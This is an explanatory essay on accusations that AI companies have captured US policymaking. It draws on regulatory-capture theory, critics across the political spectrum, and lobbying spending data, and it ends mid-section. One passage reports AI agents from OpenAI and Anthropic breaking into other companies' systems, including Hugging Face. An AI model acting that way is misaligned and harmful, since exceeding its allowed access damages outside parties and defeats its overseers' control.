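# Do AI Companies Hold Too Much Political Power in the United States? The Accusations and the Evidence

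## What does it mean to say that an industry has captured government?

Critics on the left and the right in the United States say that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gained too much control over the government that should regulate them, and that public safety has lost out to profit. Others make nearly the opposite charge, that when these companies ask for safety rules, they want rules that will keep competitors out. Both groups call what they object to *regulatory capture*, which means a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on policymakers.

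The dispute centers on the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The dispute also involves investors, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and chip suppliers, chiefly Nvidia. Their interests only partly overlap, because a chip supplier gains by selling to everyone, while a developer may benefit if its rivals can buy fewer chips.

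The White House directs federal agencies and can set policy by executive order, but only Congress can pass federal statutes. State legislatures pass their own laws, such as SB 53, an AI safety law that California passed in 2025. Watchdog groups such as Public Citizen and OpenSecrets examine the companies' disclosure filings and publish what they find.

### The ordinary channels of influence

Very little of the argument concerns bribery. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of capture in US AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues set bribes aside as less relevant to the United States. The main channels of influence are legal, and large companies in most industries use them.

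Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers, officials or their staff to influence a decision. Federal lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports on how much money was involved, which issues they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to report which side they took, so a filing can show that a company lobbied on a bill without showing what it asked for.

Public comments fill some of that gap. A federal agency that proposes a binding rule must normally publish a draft and accept written comments from anyone, including companies. Agencies also invite comments on documents with no legal force. Many companies commented on one such document, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a comment, a company publicly states its position under its own name.

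Corporations may not give money directly to candidates for federal office, though their employees may, up to a cap. But a corporation may give any amount to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not have to name its own donors. Political spending whose original donors are hidden is usually called dark money.

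Companies can also gain influence through hiring. They recruit former officials and legislative staff, and governments recruit from companies, a pattern known as the revolving door. A former Senate aide knows how their old office works and who there will return a call.

Some forms of influence do not appear in any filing. A company may affect which problems and options policymakers consider (agenda-setting), or control the technical evidence on which regulators depend (information capture). It may also have structural power, meaning that officials who need its investment, jobs or technology may treat it leniently even if nobody lobbies them. None of this is improper in itself. Regulators often lack technical expertise that companies have, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

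### Stigler's theory: rules that keep rivals out

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for its benefit. He was challenging the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help in fixing prices.

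Control over entry is the core of the theory. Stigler gave the example of oil import quotas, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. The oil companies did not ask for cash because new firms would have entered refining to claim a share of it. The quotas restricted supply and kept the gains with existing firms. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. His best-known case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former federal airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

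Voters put up with such arrangements because few of them notice. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organize better than a large, scattered group of consumers. The producers can lobby, finance campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people still associate it with him.

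In the article, Stigler argues that politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market, which does not fit well with the idea that the largest companies write the rules for themselves. Under the 1959 oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. A legislature that exempts small AI developers from a safety law would follow the same pattern.

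The theory is also difficult to apply to safety rules, because showing that a rule burdens newcomers does not settle whether the public would be better off without it. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that incumbents can bear and new competitors cannot, and many useful rules fit that definition. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The bank rules that Congress passed in 2010 were meant to make banking safer, and they drove many small banks out of business.

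### The broader definition: weak rules and no rules

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as occurring when an industry intentionally acts to shift regulation, repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own interests. This definition includes cases where firms win weaker rules, laxer enforcement or repeal, which Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*. They call the kind Stigler described *entry-barrier capture*, and observe that much of the alarm in recent decades has been about corrosive capture. Wei and colleagues apply a similarly broad definition to AI.

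Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is one possible tool of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind federally chartered banks and thrifts, so those lenders' borrowers lost the state protections. Preemption weakens regulation if it replaces state laws with weaker federal rules or none, but Congress could also replace them with a stricter national law.

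Carpenter and Moss argue that deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had a chance to approve or punish it. They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. Under *weak capture*, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off than it would be without the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence that industry influenced a safety law is usually a reason to fix the law rather than repeal it.

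### Opposite complaints about the same companies

Because critics describe two kinds of capture, they can accuse the same company of wanting both too much regulation and too little. On December 2, 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted an Axios column that described Anthropic and OpenAI as "begging" for limits on competition. The site added Stigler's complaint, that perhaps the companies just want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors."

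Five weeks earlier, the technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) had made a complaint about corrosion. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, he attacked Anthropic for promoting a very weak federal bill, which he called "a bad joke." According to Politico, which Merchant quotes, the government could block a model only when it could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.

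Stigler's version has been popular on the right. The commentator Erick Erickson opened a September column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), with the airline board's refusal to admit new carriers. Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, found the word "capture" too mild because big business had brought about the regulations in the first place. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape any rules written specifically for AI, and would rather rely on general law such as liability for harm. On the left, Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejected both President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

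Both complaints can be true of the same law. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how a large company gets its existing practices written into law, which costs it nothing further and forces competitors to meet the same standard. The public then gains little safety, while smaller competitors have to pay to comply. It is harder to believe both complaints about a single provision. For example, a power that officials can use only when foreseeable damage exceeds a billion dollars would do little to keep new competitors out, whatever its other faults. So it matters which provision a critic has in mind. The two complaints also call for opposite remedies, one for fewer rules and the other for stricter ones.

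### Why agreement is not proof

The most common evidence for capture is that a company wanted something and the government did it. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complain that generations of researchers have found such matches but few have ruled out other explanations. The official may have already held the view, as when a president takes office believing that regulation slows growth. Voters may share the company's position, in which case the official is representing them. Or the policy may serve both the public and the company, as when a company points out a drafting error that would have made a safety rule unworkable.

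The fact that an industry gained from a policy is also weak evidence of capture, because nearly every policy benefits someone. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that a search for winners, and for organizations that represent them, is "virtually certain to succeed." Evidence of a motive doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the Federal Communications Commission who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, took a senior job at a regulated company. They write that capture is plausible in that case but not proven.

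In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of railroads. Olney wrote that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, an email in which an AI executive boasts about influence in Washington is good evidence of what the executive intended, but poor evidence that it had any effect on government.

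Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some talk about capture in AI, particularly when companies make the charge and seem to gain from it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definitions rest on value judgments. Coglianese adds in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and what they assume would have happened otherwise.

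### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who claims capture. The claimant must state a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The claimant must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, the claimant must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

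This standard is hard to meet. By Carpenter and Moss's own account, the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest in the American record, and even there proof of the industry's action and intent "remains elusive." Stigler and Erickson both use the board as an example of capture, and it is the standard one, yet the evidence of causation is incomplete. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, which is a serious problem because companies exert much of their influence in private. But presuming capture whenever officials keep adopting what the industry proposes would include every case where they did so for innocent reasons, and in a dispute this partisan it would implicate nearly everyone. It is better to reserve the word "captured" for cases that meet the high standard and, in other cases, to state what the evidence does show.

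The public interest is the hardest part to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring policy against the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency with a clear mandate, but in AI the fight is often over whether to pass a statute at all, so there may be no mandate to measure against. There is also little agreement about goals. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different ones for AI regulation. Anyone who claims that the public lost therefore has to explain how they are measuring the public interest.

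### Four questions for any case

Carpenter's standard translates into four questions that anyone can put to a particular decision.

1. What did the company want?
2. Through which channel did it act?
3. Did policy change because of it?
4. By what stated standard was the public worse off?

In an invented case, a state senator introduces a bill that would make frontier developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency agency within 3 days. A developer called Halden objects. The final law allows 15 days.

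In its letter to the committee, Halden asked for 30 days, and it got a little under half of the extra time it sought. It pursued the change by lobbying, and its two registered lobbyists on the bill met the committee chair a week before the amendment appeared. Halden had also given $500,000 to a super PAC, but the super PAC spent nothing in the chair's race or any other legislator's, so the donation is probably weak evidence of influence over the bill.

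Halden's lobbying may or may not have caused the change in the deadline. If the chair's emails show that Halden's lobbyists offered 15 days as a compromise, that staff pasted their text into the bill the next morning, and that nobody else had asked for a change, then the lobbying very likely caused it. But if the emergency agency had written to the chair a month earlier to say that it could not handle reports in 3 days and needed 15, the amendment would probably have passed without Halden.

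The bill's stated purpose is to let the agency warn hospitals and utilities before an incident spreads. For that purpose, a 15-day deadline is worse than a 3-day deadline the agency could have met, but better than no law. If the emails show the pasted text, Halden achieved a small piece of weak, corrosive capture, though a single amendment is not yet the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss's definition requires. If the file contains the agency's letter instead, there was no capture, even though the company, its lobbyists and the wording of the law are the same.

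## Who accuses AI companies of holding too much political power, and how do they argue it?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone rogue and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then said that some of its models had hacked into three companies. The White House said it was monitoring the situation, and President Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. In a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Democrats and some Trump supporters said the response was limited because the president is too close to the industry.

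Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said Trump thinks "the billionaire owners of AI companies are on his side." Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and now a conservative media figure, complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in the White House and probably in the national security agencies. Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House." Reuters pointed to the industry insiders Trump had appointed and to the more than $300 million that tech companies and their executives had given to support his 2024 campaign and an allied political committee.

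These critics agree on little else, and they differ over what harm the companies' influence does.

### The left: oligarchs and campaign money

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argues that AI is the latest case of very rich people buying political power. In February, according to ScheerPost (2026), he called the political system "corrupt" because billionaires can spend without limit, and warned that Silicon Valley was preparing a $200 million super PAC. In a September release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said humanity's future cannot be "left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." His cosponsor, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, said cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck."

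Watchdog groups supply much of the detail in these accusations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. The group says corporations tend to "get the policies they bought and paid for." Its total includes money from both OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic, which have backed opposing candidates, so it is hard to say which policy the $180 million was meant to buy. The group also claims that this much money drowns out ordinary voters, which could be true even if the donors want different policies.

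Campaign Legal Center has also made a narrower accusation. Its May 5 complaint to the Federal Election Commission, described in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), alleges that two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, hid their real spending by paying through shell companies. Both belong to Leading the Future, a network that AI investors fund to elect opponents of AI regulation. The commission can check this allegation against invoices and bank records, which isn't possible for the claim about being "drowned out."

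The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence over government appointments, bases its argument on who has access to government. Its *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) profiles seven men, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as White House AI czar until March. The group reports that 12 of the 13 members of the president's science and technology council are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. The council's membership is strong evidence of access and a financial motive, but it doesn't show what the council changed.

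### The right: security and censorship

Bannon described himself to Reuters as an "anti-administrative state guy" but said he wants "a rudimentary framework of some sort of regulatory apparatus" for AI. He asked why anyone would let the companies control a national security threat. Other conservatives came to the same view through earlier disputes with social media companies. A columnist for The Blaze who has long opposed Sanders on health care and climate wrote that he shares the senator's alarm over "unaccountable tech oligarchs." He traced his concern to his fight against what he calls Big Tech censorship.

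Others on the right think the companies are fooling people who favor regulation. Bolt (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign*, argued at the conservative site Townhall that the Sanders bill serves the companies' marketing and puts American leadership at risk. Erickson and Carney, who complain that big firms want regulation, belong to the same wing of the party, so the right disagrees about who has captured whom.

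### Safety campaigners

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe object to the companies' influence because it removes an outside check. Riki Parikh is policy director of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that warns about AI's risks. In Common Dreams (2026), Parikh called Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws "an industry giveaway disguised as a competitiveness strategy." Parikh argued that the order threatened states for passing safety laws and put no credible federal rules in their place.

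Some of the companies' own employees have joined the critics. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

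The campaigners' argument depends on AI being dangerous. Sanders's complaint about oligarchs would still apply if AI turned out to be fairly harmless, because he also objects to anyone having that much money and influence.

### Schneier and Sanders on "safety" as marketing

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders think the safety debate itself helps the companies. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), a Guardian essay published on July 9, starts with local campaigns against data centers. Schneier and Sanders sympathize with the campaigners but suspect that the companies can withstand losing some of these fights and can win the ones that matter. For example, officials in Saline township, Michigan, population 3,000, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, forced a settlement,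 and are now building it.

Schneier and Sanders argue in their essay that AI companies want to capture the value that whole industries, such as software, design and legal services, now create. They call the resulting concentration of power and wealth "the greatest existential risk facing society today." People in AI usually use the term "existential risk" for human extinction.

They then argue that OpenAI's affiliates and Anthropic paid for opposite sides of a New York congressional primary because both companies profit from a mystique, the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important challenge. They conclude that the dispute over safety is "more marketing than principled concern."

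This explanation fits what the companies did, but so does the simpler explanation that the two firms disagree. A company can also benefit from a warning that is sincere and true. Later that month OpenAI had to admit the Hugging Face break-in, which was a real intrusion regardless of its effect on the company's image.

The essay's argument about agenda-setting is stronger. If one candidate has OpenAI-linked money and the other has Anthropic's, the campaign will probably be about which AI rules to adopt, and may never address whether AI companies should finance candidates at all. Narrowing the debate in this way is a real form of power, even if everyone involved is sincere.

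### Dulani's article, step by step

On October 14, three weeks before the midterms, the progressive site Truthout published the accusation in nearly its simplest form. In *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, Dulani (2026) accuses "the wealthiest tech executives on the planet" of harming the public and argues that the industry plans to "rig" government at every level, from state legislatures to Congress.

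Dulani first cites a White House event in late September, where tech executives stood beside Trump after agreeing to adopt AI safety policies voluntarily. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but it did not explicitly include legal liability or any means of enforcement. Dulani also cites corporate political spending, which had passed the 2024 election total by 12 percent months before Election Day, with crypto and AI companies at the top and "over half a billion dollars spent and counting."

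Dulani's main conclusion, drawn directly from the handshake, is that the people with the most political power "sit in Silicon Valley, not in Washington, D.C." Dulani then treats the spending as evidence of a plan to keep it that way.

The 12 percent figure comes from Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, which compares $517 million with $461 million for the whole 2024 cycle. Both totals cover corporations of every kind. *Tech Influence Watch*, a separate count of crypto and AI money by the technology critic Molly White, puts contributions from the two industries at $526.6 million, so "half a billion" is about right for money given, though some of it may still have been unspent. Much of that money has nothing to do with AI. By Dulani's own account, crypto is the largest spender, at over $200 million. The first two races in the article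 are Senate contests in which, Dulani reports, crypto super PACs spent over $12 million for one candidate in Alabama and over $10 million against another in Illinois.

The bigger problem is the inference that the companies control the White House. A president who dislikes regulation would have refused binding rules anyway, so an agreement without enforcement doesn't show that the companies were in control. About a week before the event, Cappelletti reported that Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, which put him at odds with Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His refusal of their requests would be surprising if those three men ran Washington.

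A critic could answer that the public requests are for show, and that the same executives lobby against rules in private. Revolving Door Project says that Musk reportedly helped persuade Trump in May to drop an order on frontier models, and that the order later returned in a weaker form. Dulani's argument needs evidence of this kind, which would be much stronger than the handshake because it links a specific policy change to the people who pressed for it.

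The second half of Dulani's title, which has the oligarchs "pivoting to the states," is also hard to reconcile with the first, because an industry that had captured Washington would have less need to lobby the states. Reuters reported that the Senate overwhelmingly rejected the idea of curtailing state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project describes state-level lobbying by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's political strategist, as a "backup plan" that he adopted because Congress had not preempted those laws.

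The industry also has no single plan. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports state AI laws and opposes federal efforts to freeze them without adequate safeguards. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said the hostility between the two political camps "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Dulani does establish that the companies got a deal with no enforcement and that they and the crypto firms are spending heavily. Both facts are worrying, but they fall well short of showing that anyone captured the capital.

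### How the companies and the administration reply

The White House and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters, and Anthropic declined to comment. Elsewhere, the usual reply is about competition with China. Sacks argues that rules will slow American firms in a race against Chinese competitors. Lehane wants light regulation to keep "AI with democratic values" ahead of China. According to Common Dreams, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, said that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports AI regulation, would "make us lose to China."

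This reply is stronger against some rules than others. A long halt to American development would give Chinese labs time to catch up unless they stopped too, but a duty to report serious incidents would hardly delay American companies. Parikh adds that the administration undercuts its own argument by letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. That is a fair criticism of the administration, but it doesn't apply to a developer that never asked for those sales and may be worse off because of them.

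Industry groups also deny that they oppose regulation in principle. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, was preparing an ad campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. This answers the charge only if someone is proposing a federal rule, which Parikh disputes.

Meta ran a multimillion-dollar ad campaign that presented data centers as a boon to farm towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Schneier and Sanders respond that data centers create far fewer jobs than other industrial sites. The companies' defenders can also argue that the government needs expertise, but the Revolving Door Project objects to which experts Trump chose for the science council. Earlier presidents used the council to hear from leading researchers in medicine and other fields, and knowing which AI firms to invest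 in is a different skill from judging whether a model is safe.

Another reply is that most of this activity is lawful. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which covers lobbying, and the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* extended the amendment's protection to corporations' independent election spending. But legality doesn't show how much influence the activity buys, and Campaign Legal Center argues that the Court's framework itself "undercuts the First Amendment" by letting the rich drown out everyone else.

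Some academic critics treat the companies' replies as evidence against them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The study is a useful catalog of arguments, but it "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and shouldn't be cited as if it did. Classifying "regulation stifles innovation" as a rationalization for capture is also risky, because some regulation does stifle innovation, and a company that truthfully said so would be adding to the case against itself.

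### When safety and profit conflict

The accusation that profit has displaced safety assumes that the two conflict, and sometimes they do. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As a result, its relationship with the government broke down and it lost the business to OpenAI.

In other cases a company makes money by being careful. If a coding assistant deletes a client's files, the client will probably switch to a competitor, so the developer has a strong incentive to fix the problem. The incentive is weaker when the damage falls on outsiders, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, and weakest for a rare disaster too large for the company to pay for. Liability laws strengthen the incentive to protect outsiders but add little incentive to prevent a disaster the company couldn't pay for.

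Competition makes the conflict worse. Suppose a developer could make its next model safer by waiting three months. It may lose customers to rivals if it waits alone, but it loses much less if a law makes everyone wait. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while racing to release new models.

The Sanders and Casar release lists promises that would be costly for a company to keep alone. Meta said it would "stop development," and OpenAI that it would "halt further development," if their technology outran their ability to make it safe. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models in a similar situation. The two lawmakers complained that, as of September, none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up those words. In an August essay listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders offered a structural explanation.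 They wrote that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI had founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the same market incentives then "co-opted" each lab in turn.

Safety rules can also make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Schneier and Sanders suspect that Anthropic would profit from such rules, since it presents itself as the vendor that cares about ethics and compliance. Whether they are right depends on what Anthropic has asked for in particular bills.

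### One diagnosis, many remedies

The critics who say that AI companies have too much power over government want very different things done about it.

Campaign Legal Center wants to change how the country pays for elections. It proposes disclosure rules that make money easier to trace, and stronger enforcement of the requirement that outside spending be independent of candidates and parties. Above all, it wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit. These proposals follow closely from its account of the problem, and they would cut off Anthropic's donations along with everyone else's. But overturning that framework would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, and election reform would not affect lobbying or hiring.

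The bill that Senator Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty," and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

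Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers more than its title suggests, including any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios noted that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. The company's president said Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at most mental work. If it does, the ban might cover a product already on the market.

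A deeper problem is that the president would nominate the department's secretary. If the companies already influence the president, as Sanders, Casar and Wyden all suggest, the bill could give them a more powerful agency to capture. Its board of outside experts would only advise. The bill makes the most sense to someone who expects a different president, or who thinks an official friendly to the companies would struggle to undo a ban written into the statute. It is unlikely to pass the current Republican Congress.

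In June, Sen. Bernie Sanders had proposed a different bill, which would give the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would spread the profits, but it would also give the government a stake in the growth of companies it is supposed to police.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer state regulation, a tax on AI computation, public financing of campaigns, and AI systems developed under public control. In an August essay on Schneier on Security, they argued that the US should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. Although they name concentrated corporate power as the main danger, their July essay doesn't propose breaking the companies up under antitrust law.

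Parikh asks for enforceable safety standards and "real liability when technology causes harm." Liability is useful to people who distrust regulators, because injured people can sue without waiting for an agency to act. Dickinson, who worries about big firms writing AI rules for themselves, also favors liability. People with opposite fears may find it the easiest remedy to agree on, though it comes too late for irreparable harms.

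### What the polls measure

Nearly every critic claims to speak for the public. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) says years of polling show that Americans "overwhelmingly" agree that AI must be regulated, and contrasts this with Trump's order against state laws. The contrast reasonably suggests that the government isn't responding to public opinion, but it would be stronger evidence of industry influence if majorities usually got their way on issues where no industry was lobbying. Support for "regulation" could also mean support for Bannon's rudimentary framework or for Sanders's 20-year prison terms.

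The individual polls address narrower questions. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their local area, mostly for environmental and quality of life reasons. A person can oppose a nearby data center without having any view on AI companies' political power. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own health care, which is a judgment about medicine.

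In the summer of 2026, campaigners at Guardrails, a political group that opposes the AI super PACs, argued in Common Dreams that voters already think the big AI companies are too powerful. They cited a Johns Hopkins poll in which a broad majority, including people who trust AI, supported regulating it, and a Gallup poll in which confidence in Big Tech was at an all-time low. They may well be right about voters, but neither result shows it. People can want rules for a product, or lose confidence in the company that makes it, without believing that the company has too much political power. Parikh writes that most Americans are deeply concerned about Trump's alignment with Silicon Valley. That concern is much closer to the accusation, but Parikh gives no figure for it.

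A week before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them. Their managers evidently thought public opinion could still make them lose races.

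## How much do AI companies spend on lobbying, and what does lobbying buy?

Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million over the same period, and both companies set new records in the second quarter of 2026. Both still spend much less than the older technology companies. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost three times what Anthropic and OpenAI spent together.

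All of these amounts come from the companies' quarterly disclosures. In the table below, the 2025 figures are from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The first-quarter 2026 figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are from the advocacy group Tech Oversight. Most of the second-quarter 2026 figures are from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and those for Amazon and Nvidia are from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

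Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars:

| Company | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Four quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 25.4 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
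| OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts it at about $7.5 million, up 22 percent from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own figures for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice by adding them to the companies' own totals, which should already include them, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. An Albanian news report on the same filings, 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin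 rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), gave nearly $6 million, which is probably closer to the true total.

Totals for a single company can differ too. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gave $5.3 million for its parent, Alphabet. The gap may be due to Alphabet's other businesses that lobby, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. OpenAI's total for the second quarter of 2025 depends on which entities are counted, since its for-profit company reported $620,000 and its nonprofit arm reported a separate $150,000, according to Axios (2025).

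### Compared with drugs, oil and music

The seven companies in the table spent about $82 million over the four quarters, roughly 1.5 percent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList reports for all federal lobbying in 2025. OpenSecrets reports that drug and health products companies spent a little under $400 million in 2024, and oil and gas companies about $150 million. These totals cover whole industries, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that AI developers are not yet unusual spenders.

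Meta is the exception, having spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The drug industry's main trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, has averaged about $25 million a year since 2007, based on LegiList's total.

The copyright industry, which often opposes AI developers, spends on a similar scale. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, rivaling Nvidia. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did. Both comparisons exclude in-house lobbyists. Mitch Glazier, the recording association's chief executive, said the administration's position on the association's issues had gone through "a grand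 evolution" between May and December.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That is an exaggeration, because the copyright groups want more protection from AI companies, and POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight.

### Who lobbies on AI

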